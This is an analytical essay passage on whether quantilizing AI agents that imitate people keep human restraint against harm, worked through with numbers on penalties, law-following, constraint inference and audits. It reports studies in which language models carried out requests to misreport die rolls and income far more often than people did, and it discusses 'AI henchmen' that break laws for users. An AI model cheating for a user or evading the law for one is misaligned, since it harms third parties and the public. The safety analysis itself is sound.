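*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison with people. In one study, 390 participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, and higher reports earned more money. The researchers paid another 975 people to act as human agents and follow these instructions. The machine agents were the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

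People and models both nearly always reported honestly when asked to. When the instructions told them to cheat fully, many people gave up money to report honestly, but Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent. The difference remained when people and models received each other's instructions, so the wording did not cause it.

In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had an agent report their income, and a 35 per cent tax on it went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

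These rates can serve as rough pass rates. If 40 per cent of the available actions at some high gain are harmful and a third of the harmful ones get through, 18 per cent of the performed actions at that gain are harmful. If 95 per cent get through, the share is 39 per cent, close to the 40 per cent expected with no filter. A model that behaved like these machines would therefore lose most of the protection that the human agents' refusals provide.

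The experiment does not show that copying people causes this loss. After all four models had learned from human text, developers trained them to follow instructions, and this training may have made them so compliant. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models cheated less on tax because the task evoked well-known ethical norms. If so, the models had kept some human restraint, but it was stronger in familiar settings than in an artificial dice game.

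Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting, and the ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's message. Even then, some models cheated. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

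People's honesty also depended on how they gave instructions. In two further experiments, about 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each roll, and about half when they chose examples for it to learn from. Only about 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them cause cheating without asking for it.

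The designer of a quantilizer makes a similar choice when picking a proxy utility and a value of q. A manager who would never order a fraud, perhaps out of conscience, might still tell an agent to rank plans by profit and sample from the top 1 per cent.

In a supplementary study, participants chose agents by their past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Customers who pick AI systems by past profits could likewise favour dishonest systems, and the cost bound does not limit how strongly they select.

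## Ways to put the missing costs back

A quantilizer ranks a profitable fraud above a slightly less profitable honest sale because its proxy utility contains no penalty for fraud. A designer can add a penalty, forbid fraud, keep the agent away from the top-ranked actions, or make sure the people it copies seldom commit fraud. Each fix requires some of the knowledge about harm that a quantilizer was supposed to make unnecessary.

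### Subtracting a penalty

The most direct repair is to estimate the fines, guilt and lost business a harmful act would bring a person, and subtract them from the act's score before ranking. A quantilizer's cost bound holds for any ranking, so even a badly chosen penalty can't push expected harm above 1/q times the human average. But the penalty can easily fail to reduce harm, because a quantilizer gives no extra weight to an action for being far above the cut-off. The penalty has an effect only if it moves a harmful act below the cut-off.

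The flat filter leaves four harmful acts in the 1,000 choices, with gains of 37 to 40. The table shows what happens if the designer subtracts the same whole number from each act's score.

| Fraction sampled (q) | Top harm share with no penalty | Largest penalty that changes nothing | Smallest penalty that removes all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 36 | 41 |
| 5% | 8% | 26 | 34 |
| 2% | 20% | 6 | 14 |
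| 1% | 40% | 0 | 7 |

A larger q requires a larger penalty because it lowers the cut-off. At q = 1%, enough harmless actions have gains of 34 or more to fill the top ten, so a 7-point penalty pushes a harmful act out. At q = 10%, the top 100 actions include ordinary ones with no gain, so the penalty has to cancel a harmful act's whole gain to exclude it.

Subtracting the harm to others from each act's score works better than subtracting the penalty that people actually face. That penalty is 36.5 under the flat filter, and subtracting it leaves the four acts with scores of 0.5 to 3.5. They drop out of the top 5 per cent, but at q = 10% they still outrank the ordinary actions, and the top harm share stays at 4 per cent. The same happens at q = 10% under the proportional and rising filters if the designer subtracts the penalty the offenders expected. People offend when the gain exceeds that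 penalty, so the remaining score is always above zero. If the designer subtracts the harm instead, and each act destroys 40 units of value, none of the four keeps a positive score.

Penalties work only on acts that the designer can recognise, so disguised offences keep their places in the ranking.

### Agents that follow the law

The law already describes many harmful acts, so several legal scholars want AI systems to learn from it or obey it. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn against "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and break the law for them whenever they expect to get away with it. An agent that subtracts only the expected legal penalty from its score fits that description. O'Keefe et al. think there may be a market for such agents, and they want the law to require that AI agents refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work.

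A refusal works like an unlimited penalty. If all four remaining offences are illegal and the agent recognises them, the top harm share falls to zero. But O'Keefe et al. are open to letting agents take some legal risk, and the result then depends on how the agent weighs that risk. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, reproduces a procedure that O'Keefe had suggested earlier. Under this procedure, the agent never does anything clearly illegal. In doubtful cases, it asks an adviser what legal consequences to expect and weighs them against the benefit to its user, which is Becker's calculation again. If the law on the four acts is unclear and the expected consequences come to 36.5, the agent goes ahead with all four.

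Boeglin wants developers to use the law to train systems as well as to judge them. Statutes and court decisions contain many worked examples, and he argues that lawyers agree more about whether an act is legal than people do about whether it is ethical. Legal standards can also be stricter than common practice. In 1932, an American court found it unreasonable for a tugboat to have no radio. Radios were not yet widespread in the industry, so a system trained only on tugboat owners' conduct would have learned to go without one.

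Boeglin concedes that nobody can comply perfectly with hundreds of thousands of American laws and regulations. He suggests that AI systems concentrate on laws that carry meaningful sanctions and that officials regularly enforce. This would reproduce the gaps in the human filter, such as by excusing the diplomats' illegal parking before October 2002. O'Keefe et al. see a particularly strong case for law-following AI in government, where immunity often protects officials from the consequences of breaking the law. O'Keefe et al. offer the better guide for a quantilizer, because human records are likely to contain more harm where enforcement is weak.

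An AI agent may face no legal penalty. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe one way around this: design systems to follow the rules that would bind a person in the same position, whether or not those rules legally apply to an AI. They acknowledge that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. This matters for market manipulation, because whether a large sale that moves the price is lawful can depend on the trader's intent.

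Harms the law permits are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound that other methods must complement. Boeglin also accepts that the law is incomplete, but thinks this is manageable because most AI systems will act for someone who can settle the ethical questions the law leaves open. That answer is weak when the harm falls on outsiders, because the person who decides also profits. If the most profitable harmful acts are lawful, as in the earlier example, obeying every law does not lower the top harm share.

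### Inferring what people refuse to do

Designers who can't list the harmful acts might learn them from what people avoid doing. Constraint inference looks for rewarding actions that people avoid and treats them as forbidden. The reasoning is that if people could have gained more by acting differently and didn't, something must have stopped them.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a way of ranking possible constraints. They begin by predicting behaviour from reward alone. In their model, known as maximum entropy, people usually choose well but sometimes choose badly, and the probability that someone follows a course of action ξ is

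P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z.

R(ξ) is the reward for that course of action, and Z is the sum of e^R over all available courses of action, which makes the probabilities total 1. Banning some of them makes Z smaller, so the others become more likely. The method searches for the ban that removes the most predicted behaviour without ruling out anything a demonstrator did. It then updates the prediction and repeats the search, stopping when another ban would bring the prediction only slightly closer to the record.

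Suppose 20 people each choose among plans worth 0, 2 and 3. The model predicts that about seven in ten will choose the plan worth 3, but nobody does. Adding a ban on that plan to the model makes each recorded choice 3.4 times as likely, and the whole record about 40 billion times as likely. If even one person had chosen the plan, the model could not include the ban, because the record would then be impossible.

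The method also needs a limit on what it may forbid. Otherwise, the best explanation would always be that everything people did not do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry add one simple constraint at a time and stop early. The version in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalizes the number of constraints.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned what walkers want from earlier walks across the empty space. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden. A looser stopping rule would have found more of the real obstacle but risked more false bans. In a simulated test, the method missed a real ban on moving diagonally backwards, because hardly anyone heading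 for the goal would have moved that way even without the ban. Such omissions matter little for a quantilizer, which rarely selects unrewarding actions.

The requirement that no demonstrator break the rule is a more serious problem. Suppose all the harmful acts in the 1,000 choices are price manipulations. Under the flat filter, the method could ban manipulations with gains of up to 36, which nobody committed. It could not ban those with gains of 37 to 40, because they are in the record, so the top harm share at q = 1% would stay at 40 per cent. Constraint inference finds the rules that everyone in the record obeyed, and an exact quantilizer already obeys them.

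Inferring bans from the record can help when the quantilizer samples from an inaccurate model. In the earlier example, a model that gave a tenth of its weight to unrestrained behaviour raised the top harm share at q = 1% under the rising filter from zero to 6.25 per cent. Nobody in that record committed an offence that gained 5 or more, so an inferred ban on such offences would bring the share back to zero.

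Newer methods relax some of these conditions. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the situations a reward-seeking agent enters from those that experts enter. Its formula lets the agent break an inferred rule as often as the experts do, but no more. In the 1,000 choices, this would hold the agent's harm rate to 0.4 per cent under every filter, if the classifier can distinguish manipulation from honest trading. But if the classifier could penalise every difference from the experts, the agent could only imitate them, so the designer still has to decide which differences to penalise.

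People also differ in what they want, which can look like a difference in what they are willing to do. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that existing methods assume all experts have the same rewards and that the designer already knows them. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups, learns what each group values, and infers the constraints that all the groups share. This works better for a law that everyone obeys than for conscience. If only 40 per cent of people refuse to lie for money, the refusal is not a shared constraint, so the method would probably treat it as a preference.

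In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) report a method that learned to respect several types of constraint at once from people or systems that performed the task in different ways. Researchers are still studying how to learn constraints from records that contain no unsafe behaviour, as in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026).

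However, the record does not show why a behaviour is missing from it. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres an hour because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 metres per second squared because its engine isn't powerful enough. Their method treats the two limits alike. Similarly, a profitable trade may be missing because traders think it is wrong, have never thought of it, or are too slow to carry it out.

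Why demonstrators avoided an action matters once the agent can do more than they could. A designer who gives the agent a faster connection to the exchange will want to lift the bans that reflect human slowness, but can't tell from the inferred bans alone which ones those are. Keeping every ban is safer, but it rules out harmless improvements that people were merely unable to make. If the designer lifts them all, the agent could be permitted to do things that people had refused to do on principle.

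Records from before and after a change in penalties can help to separate the causes. For example, the New York parking data show where diplomats wanted to park while they had immunity, and what they gave up under enforcement. They still knew how to park illegally, and still could, after enforcement began in October 2002, so ignorance and inability can't explain the difference. Such comparisons are rare, and they can isolate a restraint only if it changes while people's knowledge and abilities stay the same.

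### Discarding the top of the ranking

Trimming requires less knowledge of individual acts. In the earlier example, discarding the top 1 per cent of actions removed all the harm under the flat filter but did little or no good under the other two.

One reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* adds that the standard guarantee assumes only that the proxy and the true value are close on average across human actions. If the designer also knows that the gap grows quickly towards the top of the distribution, leaving that part out can give a better guarantee.

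Even under a flat filter, the benefit depends on the size of the penalty. If the expected penalty were 20.5 instead of 36.5, people would commit all the harmful acts with gains of 21 or more. At q = 2%, the top harm share would then be 40 per cent both before and after trimming, because the actions just below the top would be as harmful as those at the top. The trimmed agent also draws from half as many actions, which doubles the ceiling set by the cost bound.

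Trimming also discards the rare successes that a system meant to cure cancer would need. If one research plan in a thousand would lead to a cure, and these plans score highest, an agent that skips the top 1% never picks one, while a quantilizer with q = 1% picks one a tenth of the time.

According to another reply in the forum discussion, 100 steps that are each at the 99th percentile of what people do are not equivalent to one plan at the 99th percentile. Hardly anyone performs that well at every step, so an agent built to combine such moderate steps into an exceptional result soon reaches situations that the human data don't cover, and the usual guarantee no longer applies. The reply suggests that moderation at each step might still bring some benefit, but does not explain how.

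### Sampling more widely and choosing whom to copy

Raising q lowers the guaranteed ceiling on harm, even when nobody knows which acts are harmful. Under the flat filter, raising q from 1% to 10% reduces the top harm share from 40 to 4 per cent and the average gain from 38.5 to 13.8. Actual harm can rise even as the ceiling falls. Under the rising filter, raising q from 5% to 10% increases the share from zero to 4 per cent, because the wider sample includes people's petty offences.

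The loss of performance may also be too large to accept. In Carey's hopping task, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, so a more cautious setting would have lost nearly all the benefit of quantilizing.

The remaining option is to copy better people. *When to use quantilization* notes that no strategy can guarantee good performance without assuming something about how the demonstrators behave. If the designer could find demonstrators who commit half as many harmful acts at every level of gain, the flat filter would leave two harmful acts instead of four, and the top harm share at q = 1% would fall to 20 per cent. Demonstrators who give up only small offences would not change these figures, because the small offences were already missing.

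Choosing demonstrators by their results can make matters worse. Suppose a firm records only the most profitable tenth of all trades and runs a quantilizer with q = 10% on them. The agent then draws from the top 1 per cent of all trades, so a harmful trade can become 100 times as likely as among traders generally. In the 1,000 choices under the flat filter, harmful choices would make up 40 per cent of that top 1 per cent, even though q = 10% looks much more cautious.

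### How large an audit has to be

A designer who relies on the demonstrators needs to know how often they do harm. The number of randomly chosen actions an auditor must check to estimate a harm rate p to within a margin m is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

for an estimate that falls within the margin 95 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 0.4 per cent, estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 3,800 checks. Halving the margin takes about 15,300. An audit of only 100 actions would find no harm two times in three.

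Auditors may instead want to show that harm is rarer than some limit. If they check n actions and find no harm, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A clean audit of 750 actions therefore supports a limit of 0.4 per cent. At q = 1%, the cost bound then allows a top harm share of 40 per cent, so a clean audit of that size gives very little reassurance about a quantilizer.

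At q = 1%, using the cost bound to show that the top harm share is below 1 per cent requires showing that the average rate is below 0.01 per cent, which takes a clean audit of about 30,000 actions. If the auditor checks the top 1 per cent directly, a clean audit of about 300 actions is enough. The designer still needs a record of about 30,000 actions to have 300 in the top 1 per cent, but a computer can rank them by proxy utility and the auditor can ignore the rest.

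A separate audit of the top also shows which kind of filter applies. Suppose a much larger record has the same proportions as the 1,000 choices. An auditor who drew 100 actions at random from its top 1 per cent would find about 40 harmful ones under the flat filter, 6 under the proportional filter and none under the rising filter. A random sample of the whole record can't distinguish the three filters, because the average rate of harmful actions is 0.4 per cent under each.

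The auditor can then remove the harmful acts, but other harmful acts may take their places, so the auditor has to keep checking until harmless actions fill the whole top fraction. In the 1,000 choices under the flat filter, the auditor would have to check 14 actions from the top down to find ten harmless ones. With an expected penalty of 20.5, the auditor would need to check about 17, because more offences lie just below the first ten. The auditor also has to start again whenever the designer changes the proxy utility, for example by adding a penalty, because different actions then rise to the top.

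All these audits can miss disguised harm. Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about one corporate fraud in three comes to light. If auditors recognise harmful acts at roughly the same rate, a clean check of 300 top actions shows only that fewer than 3 per cent are harmful. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 900 clean checks, and more if offenders hide their largest gains most carefully.

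Audits that count harmful acts can also miss how much damage each one does. Even if an auditor recognises every harmful act, 300 clean checks can't rule out that nearly 1 per cent of the top actions would cause a market crash. If a crash does $1 billion of damage, the expected cost could be almost $10 million each time the agent acts.
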